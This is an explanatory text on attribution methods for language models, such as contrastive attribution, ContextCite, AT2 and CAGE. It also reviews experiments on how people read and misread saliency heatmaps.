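Methods can disagree because one of them is wrong or because they measure different things. In the invented heatmap of the film review, "superb" scores +2.2, "acting" +0.5, "but" +0.4 and "thin" −1.3. If "plot" scores −0.1, ranking these five words by score puts "thin" last, while ranking them by absolute value puts it second. The two rankings have a τ of only 0.4, even though they use the same scores. Attention rollout never gives negative scores, while LIME and Integrated Gradients do, so a comparison that keeps the signs mixes a ranking by size with rankings by signed score.

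Methods also differ in the reference they use. Neely and colleagues masked words for LIME but used the padding token for the other methods that needed a reference. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value score "not" and "bad" differently for another legitimate reason, which is that leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a word, while the Shapley value divides a total among the words.

Grad-SHAP averages gradients at random points between references and the input, so with a single reference and no added noise, it estimates the same quantity as Integrated Gradients. In that case, the τ of 0.50 between the two methods on DistilBERT is probably due largely to sampling error. More samples would bring their scores closer together, and running Grad-SHAP twice would show how much its scores vary between runs.

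Two attribution methods can disagree because at least one of them is wrong or because they measure different quantities. A developer can often tell which by giving both methods the same target, reference and treatment of signs, and by increasing the number of samples. If the methods measure different quantities, the developer has to decide which quantity the task requires.

Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement between explanation methods regularly frustrates practitioners, who often resolve it with ad hoc rules of thumb. Neely and colleagues advise trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match human intuition for the task, a procedure that selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

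## Use on generating models: targets, long contexts and chains of reasoning

A sentiment classifier picks one of two labels, so a developer can easily choose what to explain. A model that writes a reply picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and does this hundreds of times. The developer must decide which token to explain, what to compare it with and how finely to divide the input. The model's own sentences add a further difficulty, because they are outputs to explain and also join the prompt as input for later tokens.

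### Why this token and not that one

Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig proposed for language models in 2022, explains why the model wrote one token rather than a particular alternative. The target is the difference between their logits:

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{written token}) - \ell(\text{alternative})$$

Suppose a model writes a comma where it could have written "and". One word in the prompt adds 3 to both logits, perhaps because it makes any continuation of the sentence more likely. Its contrastive score is 3 − 3 = 0. Another word adds 0.6 to the logit for the comma and 0.1 to the logit for "and", so its score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. An ordinary heatmap for the comma's logit would show the first word five times as strongly as the second, although only the second favours the comma over "and".

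Any linear method can compute these scores by subtracting one heatmap from the other, but the result depends on which alternative is chosen. In "The keys to the cabinet are", comparing "are" with "is" should highlight "keys", while comparing it with "were" should highlight whatever set the tense. The word that adds 3 to both logits may also be why the model considered a comma or "and" at all, but its effect cancels out in this contrast.

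### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this target to study why small open models fail on standard benchmarks. They collected 926 failures of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. The tasks covered instruction following, mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, where the average input had 12,374 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first token where the output went wrong and an alternative that would have led to a correct output. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

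Only about 196 failures, or 21%, met these conditions. On instruction following and agent tasks, the team excluded about two thirds of the failures because it found no replacement token that led to a recovery. The method therefore suits failures that depend on a single token, which most of these did not clearly do.

In one example, the prompt was a request for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. Tan and colleagues scored the prompt with AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through the softmax as well as the value vectors. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in the smallest model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

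Readers need to know the instruction to conclude from the heatmap that the weight is too low. This conclusion adds to the fact that the model disobeyed, because a model can also fail to follow an instruction it has registered. In another case, the model should have started its answer with double angle brackets but wrote "First". The words about brackets counted against "First", but the word "First" earlier in the prompt outweighed them, and the wrong token led by 5.25 logits. A developer might well treat these two failures differently, and the outputs alone don't distinguish them.

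An appendix to the study covers 57 failures from the three benchmarks other than the agent tasks, fewer than the percentages in the main text imply. The token heatmap explained 34 and left 23 unclear. Tan and colleagues explained some of the 23 by tracing relevance from layer to layer. Mathematics was the hardest subject, and in the first round of labelling the annotators found a pattern in only 5 of its 16 failures, compared with 18 of 21 in instruction following. When a model computes 1.0175 to the power of 20 and gets the third digit wrong, no token in the prompt accounts for the mistake.

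"Explained" here means that two of the researchers recognized a pattern in the heatmap, which is a judgement of plausibility. At first they agreed on the category for 71% of instruction failures, 50% of mathematics failures and 47% of coding failures. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 coding failures.

A separate test on 60 failures doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It masks the top-scored tokens one after another until the model no longer prefers the wrong token:

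| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures where the preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The two versions of LRP are nearly tied, so the treatment of the softmax made little difference here. Gradients did worse, perhaps partly because a gradient's length has no sign and can't separate tokens that support the error from tokens that oppose it. The table has no row for random tokens, so it doesn't show how easily the preference changes when randomly chosen tokens are removed. Even when the preference changes, the model may still not write the right token.

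Tan and colleagues also scored the same instruction failures in larger models. As model size increased, the scores of the instruction, the rest of the query and the answer so far all shifted towards the correct token. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scores add up to roughly the logit difference, so their total has to shift towards the correct token when a larger model prefers it, whatever the reason. Since all three scores shifted in the same direction, only the division of the total among them could support the claim.

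The model's start token often gets a disproportionately large score, so the researchers greyed it out and rescaled the other scores. This makes the heatmaps readable, but the visible scores no longer add up to the target. In one case where the model got a mathematics problem wrong, most of the support for the wrong answer came from the start token.

### Sentences as the unit

A heatmap of 12,000 tokens is hard to read, and leave-one-out needs a run for every token. People who check a model's answer against a long document usually want to know which sentences the answer came from. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) scores sentences and needs far fewer runs.

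The procedure deletes random sets of sentences from the context. For each shortened context, it computes the probability that the model would write the original response, without generating a new one. It converts these probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear formula to them with one coefficient per sentence, which is that sentence's score.

Suppose two sentences in a document state the same date, and the log-odds of the response are 3 if at least one is present and −1 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0. If each sentence is present in half of ContextCite's random sets, the log-odds average 3 with a given sentence and 1 without it, so each gets a score of 2. ContextCite therefore identifies repeated evidence that leave-one-out misses. But because the two sentences interact, no linear formula can reproduce their effect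 exactly. The best one predicts log-odds of 4 with both sentences, 2 with one and 0 with neither, so it is off by 1 in every case.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) runs this procedure with 32 to 256 deletions per example. That is practical for one document but takes a lot of compute for a service that attributes every answer. With 32 deletions, the fit also can't determine the separate effects of hundreds of sentences unless most of those effects are close to zero.

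They judge the scores by two measures. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after deletion of the $k$ highest-scoring sources, which may be sentences or tokens. It resembles comprehensiveness, except that the target is a whole passage. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they delete random sets of sources, add up the scores of those that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities. The LDS tests all the scores, including their relative sizes, but because it uses only ranks, doubling every score wouldn't change it.

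### A learned weight for each attention head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the cost with AT2, which learns once, for each model, how far to trust each attention head. Write $\bar a_h(s)$ for the attention that head $h$ pays to source $s$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar a_h(s)$$

where the $\theta_h$ are learned coefficients. Suppose one head gives two sentences attention of 0.5 and 0.1, and a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average puts the second sentence first, at 0.45 against 0.30. If the first head has a coefficient of 2 and the second only 0.1, the first sentence wins by 1.01 to 0.28.

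AT2 learns the coefficients $\theta_h$ from 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions in each, adjusting the coefficients until the scores predict the deletions' effects. This takes about 64,000 forward passes. Attributing a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 responses, AT2 has therefore used less compute in total, including training, than ContextCite with 32 deletions per response.

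On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many deletions. It consistently beat gradients and average attention, which did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general training set worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

These results refine the case against attention weights. Some heads' weights reliably correlate with the effects of deleting tokens, and training can find those heads, although a weight doesn't measure what a token contributes. Because the link is only a correlation, it may fail on texts unlike the training examples. AT2 also has an advantage over gradients because it learns from the same kind of deletion that the tests use.

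### Answers that rest on earlier steps

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer may depend on the prompt mainly through that reasoning. Suppose an answer draws 0.7 of its support from an intermediate token and 0.3 from word B in the prompt, and the intermediate token depends entirely on word A, also in the prompt. An attribution method that counts only direct links from the answer to the prompt scores B at 0.3 and A at 0.

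That result correctly describes what would happen if A were removed and the written steps stayed the same. But someone who asks where the answer came from usually wants to know what would happen if the model had reasoned without A in the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, estimate this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It starts with any ordinary attribution method and scores every generated sentence against the prompt and all earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores sum to 1. If $W$ is the table of these shares, the total influence is

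$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

$W$ contains the direct links, $W^2$ contains the paths with one intermediate step, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier text. In the example, A gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and B gets 0.3. If the intermediate token had come half from A and half from B, A would get 0.35 and B would get 0.65.

The arithmetic resembles that of attention rollout, with written steps in place of layers, and has similar weaknesses. A sentence that makes the answer less likely gets no score. Rescaling also hides how strong an influence is. If a model would write "Let me work this out" after almost any prompt, two prompt sentences might have effects of only 0.02 and 0.01, but rescaling turns these into shares of 2/3 and 1/3.

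A third weakness is that CAGE passes credit through a step in proportion to each source's influence on the whole step, even when the answer uses only part of it. Suppose the step "Tom has 5 apples" takes the name from one prompt sentence and the number from another, and the answer uses only the number. CAGE still credits both sentences.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. One test used arithmetic word problems with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the real ones. Its measure, attribution coverage, is the share of real sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. Each cell gives the result for direct attribution and then for CAGE:

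| Underlying method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.551 / 0.635 | 0.160 / 0.151 | 0.382 / 0.414 | 0.582 / 0.580 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.518 / 0.621 | 0.148 / 0.153 | 0.353 / 0.378 | 0.406 / 0.399 |
| Deleting sentences, change in all next-token probabilities | 0.411 / 0.483 | 0.441 / 0.502 | 0.368 / 0.456 | 0.423 / 0.446 |
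| Replacing words with another model's suggestions | 0.252 / 0.437 | 0.309 / 0.472 | 0.196 / 0.458 | 0.250 / 0.436 |
| Deleting sentences, change in the output's probability | 0.237 / 0.420 | 0.262 / 0.437 | 0.191 / 0.442 | 0.230 / 0.425 |

CAGE did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gains are large for the last two methods and small or absent for the two that use gradients. The measure assumes that a good explanation spreads credit about evenly over the real sentences. This is a human expectation and may not describe the model.

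Walker and Ewetz also deleted prompt sentences in order of score and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the word problems, with an average gain of 16%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on two other datasets with the two larger models, with an average gain of 11%. The abstract describes the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but it comes from the coverage test.

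The two tests favor different underlying methods. On Llama 3 3B, CAGE had much better coverage with Integrated Gradients (0.635) than with sentence deletion (0.420). But in one of the deletion tests, where lower is better, sentence deletion scored 0.213 and Integrated Gradients 0.229. CAGE consistently improved on each underlying method, which is good evidence that indirect influence matters. A more direct check would be to remove a prompt sentence, let the model write a new chain, and see whether the answer changes.

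### Probabilities only, or text only

AttnLRP needs the model's gradients and AT2 its attention weights. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given response, and so does the method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. Instead of deleting a prompt token, this method treats its identity as unknown. If $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the response and $p_i$ the token in question, the score is

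$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ in place of } p_i)\; P(t \mid \text{rest of the prompt})}$$

The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. The model predicts each token only from those before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to account for the tokens after the gap.

For example, suppose the gap could hold "superb" or "dull" with equal probability, and the response has a probability of 0.8 after "superb" and 0.2 after "dull". The average is 0.5, so "superb" scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A negative score means other plausible words would have made the response more likely. The method largely avoids broken sentences because unlikely replacements have little weight. But a word that the context makes certain scores zero, no matter how much the response depends on its meaning.

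The average also needs one run per vocabulary entry for each prompt token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a prompt of 30 tokens takes 1.5 million runs. Restricting the sum to the most likely replacements would reduce the number of runs, but the researchers leave that to future work. They tested the method on seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. In most cases it did better than five other methods or came close, which is encouraging but gives little evidence about long prompts or large models.

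Many commercial models return only text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute for such models in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a network to give a low "energy" to pairs that belong together and a high energy to mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that they fit a chosen output sentence well and the remaining ones fit it badly. The system has about 181 million parameters and, once trained, needs no further queries to the target model.

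Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal. Suppose, for example, that a prompt says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and then asks where the tower is. Deleting the first sentence would change little, because the model would probably answer "Paris" anyway. But a network that has learned which sentences belong together will probably select that sentence, because it fits the answer.

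The agreement figures raise a similar concern. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote biographies from lists of facts. The substitute's top choice was among the facts scored highest by simple text matching in 71% of cases, and among those scored highest by leave-one-out in 58%. Ties make some of these comparisons easier than others, so the gap is approximate. But text matching doesn't use the model at all, so close agreement with it isn't evidence of faithfulness.

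Deletion tests can be run with text-only access. Rezaee and colleagues define a version that removes the selected sentences, asks the model for a new response, and uses a separate language model to check whether the new response still implies the originally generated sentence. This measures the model's behaviour directly, but it can miss small effects. If a deletion lowers a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the model may still write the same text. Without access to probabilities, only repeated sampling would reveal the change. Identifying which heads or layers carried the influence requires access to the model's internal signals.

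### Acting on the scores

The most convincing practical result is in question answering. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset comes with several passages, two of which contain the needed information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer once, kept the passages that AT2 scored highest, and had the model answer again. The answers improved on a test of 4,000 questions, and by more than when average attention or 32 deletions per question was used to choose the passages. This improvement doesn't depend on how faithfulness is measured. It doesn't prove that the scores are faithful, though, because picking passages relevant to the question would also help, even if the model had ignored them the first time.

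*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* gives a smaller example, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's probabilities favoured an ending that would fit "Sentence". When the label was changed to "Sentence", the reply began "The answer is 1997". The scores helped identify a useful edit, but this is a single prompt, and a developer might have found the same edit by trying a few labels.

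Tan and colleagues didn't invent AttnLRP, so their study is a partly independent test of it on failures that developers would recognize. They propose using the scores to rewrite prompts, monitor training and decide which tokens to emphasize when training on human preferences. They tracked the scores through the training of one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, but didn't use them to change a training run or repair a deployed system. In all three works, the researchers who interpreted the scores had designed or adapted the method. We can't tell from their success whether an outside developer or auditor would draw the right conclusion from the same heatmap.

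## Experiments with readers: how heatmaps are misread

Someone has to turn attribution scores into colours before an outside developer or auditor can read a heatmap, and this step alone can change what the heatmap seems to show.

### From scores to colours

Display software often divides a text's scores by the largest one, so the top word always gets the darkest colour. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become 1 and 0.5, and so do scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The two heatmaps look the same, although the second text's scores are 40 times as large.

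Using the same divisor for every text avoids this. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) divided every SHAP value by 0.405, the largest in its data. On that scale, a score of 0.02 gets 5% of the full colour and a score of 0.4 gets 99%. But one extreme score in any text makes all the other texts pale. Printing the largest score next to the heatmap helps with either kind of scaling.

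Most people expect one colour per word, but the model may have split the word into pieces. Suppose a word's three pieces score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the next word scores 0.25. If the software adds up the pieces, the word gets 0.6 and looks more important than its neighbour. If it averages them, the word gets 0.2 and looks less important. Adding is the natural choice for scores that satisfy completeness, because it preserves the total. But the pieces can interact, so the sum may not equal the effect of deleting the whole word. A developer who uses leave-one-out should therefore mask all the pieces at once. Adding can also hide opposing scores, because pieces that score +0.5 and −0.5 cancel and leave the word white.

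Heatmap software commonly drops the sign of a score in one of two ways, and each misleads readers differently. In the invented heatmap of the film review, "thin" scores −1.3 for the "positive" logit. If the software colours words by absolute value, "thin" has the second-darkest colour and looks like evidence for a positive review. If the software replaces negative scores with zero, "thin" is white and looks irrelevant. Using a different colour for each sign solves the problem. Blue and orange are preferable to red and green, which many colour-blind people can't tell apart.

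### What affects readers besides the colour

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the colours as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words in different shades of red, and told them that a model was analysing the sentiment. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so if people had gone by the shade alone, no other property of a word would have affected its rating.

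The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, and they rose gradually over the session. A word also got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were darker.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people who saw Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

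| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order in the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capitalization, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

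Word length was the only factor that had an effect every time, and Jacovi and colleagues found the effect again in two further experiments. A likely cause is that the same shade covers a larger area behind "disappointing" than behind "bad". Rare long words also tend to be split into more tokens, so software that adds up the token scores can give these words a darker shade as well.

Some of the other effects are arguably not mistakes. If each heatmap has its own scale, a shade is meaningful only relative to the other shades in the sentence, so it is sensible to consider a word's rank. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3 although it was red. This doubt was justified because the shades were random. The same doubt would be a problem if the heatmap were faithful and the model did rely on full stops, because readers would discount what they need to learn.

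Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they used their statistical model of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made those words paler or darker. This removed the drift over the session but replaced the effect of word length with a different, equally distorting one. The other remedy was a bar chart with a bar of the same width for every word. It removed the effect of word length, as one would expect if the coloured area causes it. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects, including that of rank. Bars still seem better for short texts, since they need no statistical model and the reader can see where 0 and 1 are.

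Neighbouring words can also affect how important a word looks. In the first experiment by Jacovi and colleagues, 64 people rated the importance of randomly shaded words in Wikipedia sentences. When a word of medium shade followed a darker word in the same phrase, as "York" follows "New", its rating went up. When the darker neighbour wasn't part of the same phrase, the rating went down. In the second experiment, 36 people saw SHAP scores for BART, a transformer used for fact-checking. This time only the next word in the same phrase had a significant effect, and it was the only kind of neighbour that hadn't had one in the first experiment. Jacovi and colleagues suspect the results differ because the SHAP scores of adjacent words are related. The two experiments are decent evidence that neighbours matter, but they don't establish in which direction. If people are meant to see "New York" as a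 unit, it would be better to score and colour the whole phrase.

### Tasks that a heatmap should help with

A person can read every shade of a heatmap correctly and still learn nothing useful about the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) therefore gave people three tasks in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. The models were convolutional networks, not transformers, and they classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts by subject.

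- Better model: two models give a text the same label. People see the text with each model's top three words or phrases and choose the more reasonable model.
- Predicted label: people see only the top three words or phrases and guess which label the text belongs to. The attribution method gets credit if they choose the model's label, even when the model is wrong.
- True label: the model is unsure. People see its label and probabilities, with the top evidence for and against the label in separate lists, and guess the correct label without seeing the text.

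A confident answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and an unsure answer scores 0.5 or −0.5. The table gives the average scores for some of the nine methods. Grad-CAM-Text is a gradient method for convolutional networks.

| Method | Better model, reviews | Better model, abstracts | Predicted label, reviews | Predicted label, abstracts | True label, reviews, model right | True label, reviews, model wrong |
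|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.54 | −0.55 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.51 | −0.42 |

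On the product reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlights at helping people identify the worse model, even though one model was clearly better (F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81). LRP with phrases helped somewhat on the abstracts. People also tended to prefer whichever model had more highlighted text, although the amount of highlighting is a matter of display, not model quality.

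The last two columns suggest that people mostly followed the model's label. They did well when the label was right and badly when it was wrong, and this pattern was much the same with real explanations as with random ones.

LIME conveyed the predicted label very well. But a method could do equally well by picking out "excellent" whenever the model predicts "positive", whether or not the model used the word, so this result concerns plausibility more than faithfulness. LRP worked better with phrases than with single words, which is useful for anyone designing a display. On the abstracts, even random phrases conveyed the label slightly better than LRP's top words.

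### Predicting and changing what a model does

If an explanation helps people understand a model, they should get better at predicting its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, predicted its output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. In another, they predicted what the model would do after an edit to the input. Half of the model's original predictions were wrong, so knowing the true label did not help.

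For a recurrent network that classified film reviews, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval ±9.6). For a model that predicted income from a table of personal data, it raised accuracy by 11.3 points (±8.8). The text result doesn't rule out a real benefit, since a gain of 10 points lies within the interval. But the students always took the test without explanations before the test with them, so practice may account for part of any gain.

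One of their examples also shows why scaling matters. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words weights of at most 0.04 in absolute value, plus a constant of 0.91 not tied to any word. The students had to predict whether the label would change if the review read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The label did change, but only 7 of the 13 answers students gave after seeing an explanation from one of the methods were right. LIME's tiny weights at least showed that it had found no important word, while a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would have given one of those five words the darkest colour.

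The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A developer therefore can't find out whether a heatmap is useful by asking people to rate it.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gives people more chance to learn. Its models separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people are right about 60% of the time and BERT about 90%. Participants guessed the model's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example. During training, they saw highlights that updated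 as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews.

None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the label of a test review, but some helped them edit reviews to change the model's confidence. With a simple linear model, people who had trained with highlights based on the model's own coefficients lowered its confidence in test reviews by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for people who had trained without highlights. With BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients improved editing on the test reviews. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and people who saw its coefficients and a list of its strongest cue words became significantly better at changing BERT's confidence.

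Over 40% of all edits were on highlighted text, so people didn't simply ignore the highlights. The more likely explanation is that a heatmap shows which words mattered in one review, while the test was about other reviews. A list of cue words applies to all reviews. The result shows that looking at 20 heatmaps taught people little about BERT, though the heatmaps may still have been right about the reviews they explained.

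*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes interviews about the same kind of task. All eight participants were confused when they saw only the predictive words. They each made up different interpretations, and some eventually ignored the highlights. When they saw broader patterns behind the words, generated by a language model, all eight began to reason about those patterns, and seven accepted some but not others. This suggests that single words are the wrong way to present general lessons about a model, but the sample is tiny, and a plausible pattern may still be fabricated.

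Explanations can also make people worse at a task, at least with images. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowdworkers images that a classifier had mislabeled and asked which of five wrong labels it had chosen. Accuracy was 0.63 with heatmaps and 0.73 without them. In an earlier, less controlled experiment, it was 0.73 with heatmaps and 0.81 without. Accuracy fell mostly on images where the classifier had confused similar-looking things or had probably relied on the background. Each worker in the heatmap group saw five heatmaps at once, so a single good one might do less harm. We shouldn't assume the same loss for text, but the study gives us reason not to assume that adding a heatmap is harmless.

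### Recent studies with language models

Newer experiments with language models have mostly tested aids other than attribution heatmaps. In *HoT* (2025), the model writes tags around the facts it refers to, and the software highlights them. With these highlights, people checked the model's answers about 15 seconds faster but were also more inclined to believe an answer was right. *HoT* still estimates that the highlights would improve people's overall accuracy on real datasets, presumably because most answers there are correct, so the improvement would be of little use to someone whose job is to catch the wrong ones.

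A chain of reasoning can have the same effect. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which people couldn't check the answers themselves. Seeing the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made people trust the answer more whether or not it was correct, so they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

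The results are more encouraging when the display summarizes many outputs. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), people compared two groups of generated texts and looked for a systematic difference. Without help, fewer than 60% found a difference in gender and only 25% found a difference in the crops mentioned. More people succeeded when they were shown the relevant token pattern, especially for the crops. As with the cue words for BERT, people seem to learn more from a pattern that covers many texts than from marks on one. However, this comparison favors the patterns because people were always shown the right one.

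*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that adds a written explanation to the heatmap. The tool computes scores by gradients, Integrated Gradients or occlusion, then has another language model write the explanation from a picture of the heatmap and a list of the top tokens. This may help people who can't read a table of scores. The writing step can also introduce errors, so the tool checks the explanation.

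Experiments with people are slow, and some researchers replace human readers with a language model in prediction tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can make predictions without using the explanations. If the stand-in can classify a film review by itself, it will usually agree with any accurate classifier, even if the heatmap is random. A fair test would therefore need to include at least one condition with no explanation and one with a false explanation. Even that test wouldn't detect how word length affects what a person notices in a heatmap.

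### Four conclusions that don't follow

People often assume that the model didn't use an unmarked word. Schuff and colleagues collected comments to this effect, including one participant's remark that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname. Participants also treated very pale words and white words as categorically different, although their scores may be almost the same. A word can be white because its score is too small to show on the scale, because its supporting and opposing effects cancel, or, with leave-one-out, because another word carries the same information. White therefore means only that the word's net score, by this method and for this target, is small compared with the darkest word's. One can test whether the model uses the word at all by removing it together with its likely substitutes.

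If the attribution method is faithful, the highlighted words in a review are ones that raised its score for "fake", but the highlights don't give a reason, as a person would. In the hotel reviews, they suggested that BERT associated "My" and "family" with fake reviews. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues suggest that fake reviews may tend to mention things other than the hotel. That explanation came from people, not from the heatmap, which would look the same if the model had merely learned that "My" is common in fake reviews. The explanation is a hypothesis, which one can test by replacing "my family and I" with "we" in a hundred reviews and adding other details unrelated to the hotel to a hundred more.

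A heatmap in which both words of "not good" are dark can't show whether each would have its effect without the other, though it is easy to assume that it would. The heatmap shows only that each word has a relatively large share of the output, or a relatively large effect when removed alone, depending on the method. The experiments on neighbours suggest that readers do combine some words on their own, but by phrase and proximity, whereas a transformer can also combine a "hardly" at the start of a sentence with an adjective at the end.

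The most tempting mistake is to trust a model because its heatmaps look sensible. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Asked to pick the correct prediction from four shown with their explanations, they succeeded only about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Similarly, in the text experiments, LIME's top words led people to the classifier's label nearly as reliably when it was wrong as when it was right, with scores of 0.64 and 0.74 on the Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni product reviews.

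Suppose a film-review classifier reacts strongly to "superb" but ignores negation. Its heatmaps will look sensible for every enthusiastic review, and a developer won't learn from them that the classifier misreads "far from superb". A sensible heatmap means only that this one prediction shows no obvious sign of relying on a bad cue. An odd heatmap is a reason to investigate, though the attribution method may be at fault rather than the model. To judge whether the classifier is sound, the developer has to measure its accuracy on new reviews, including some written to contain negation.
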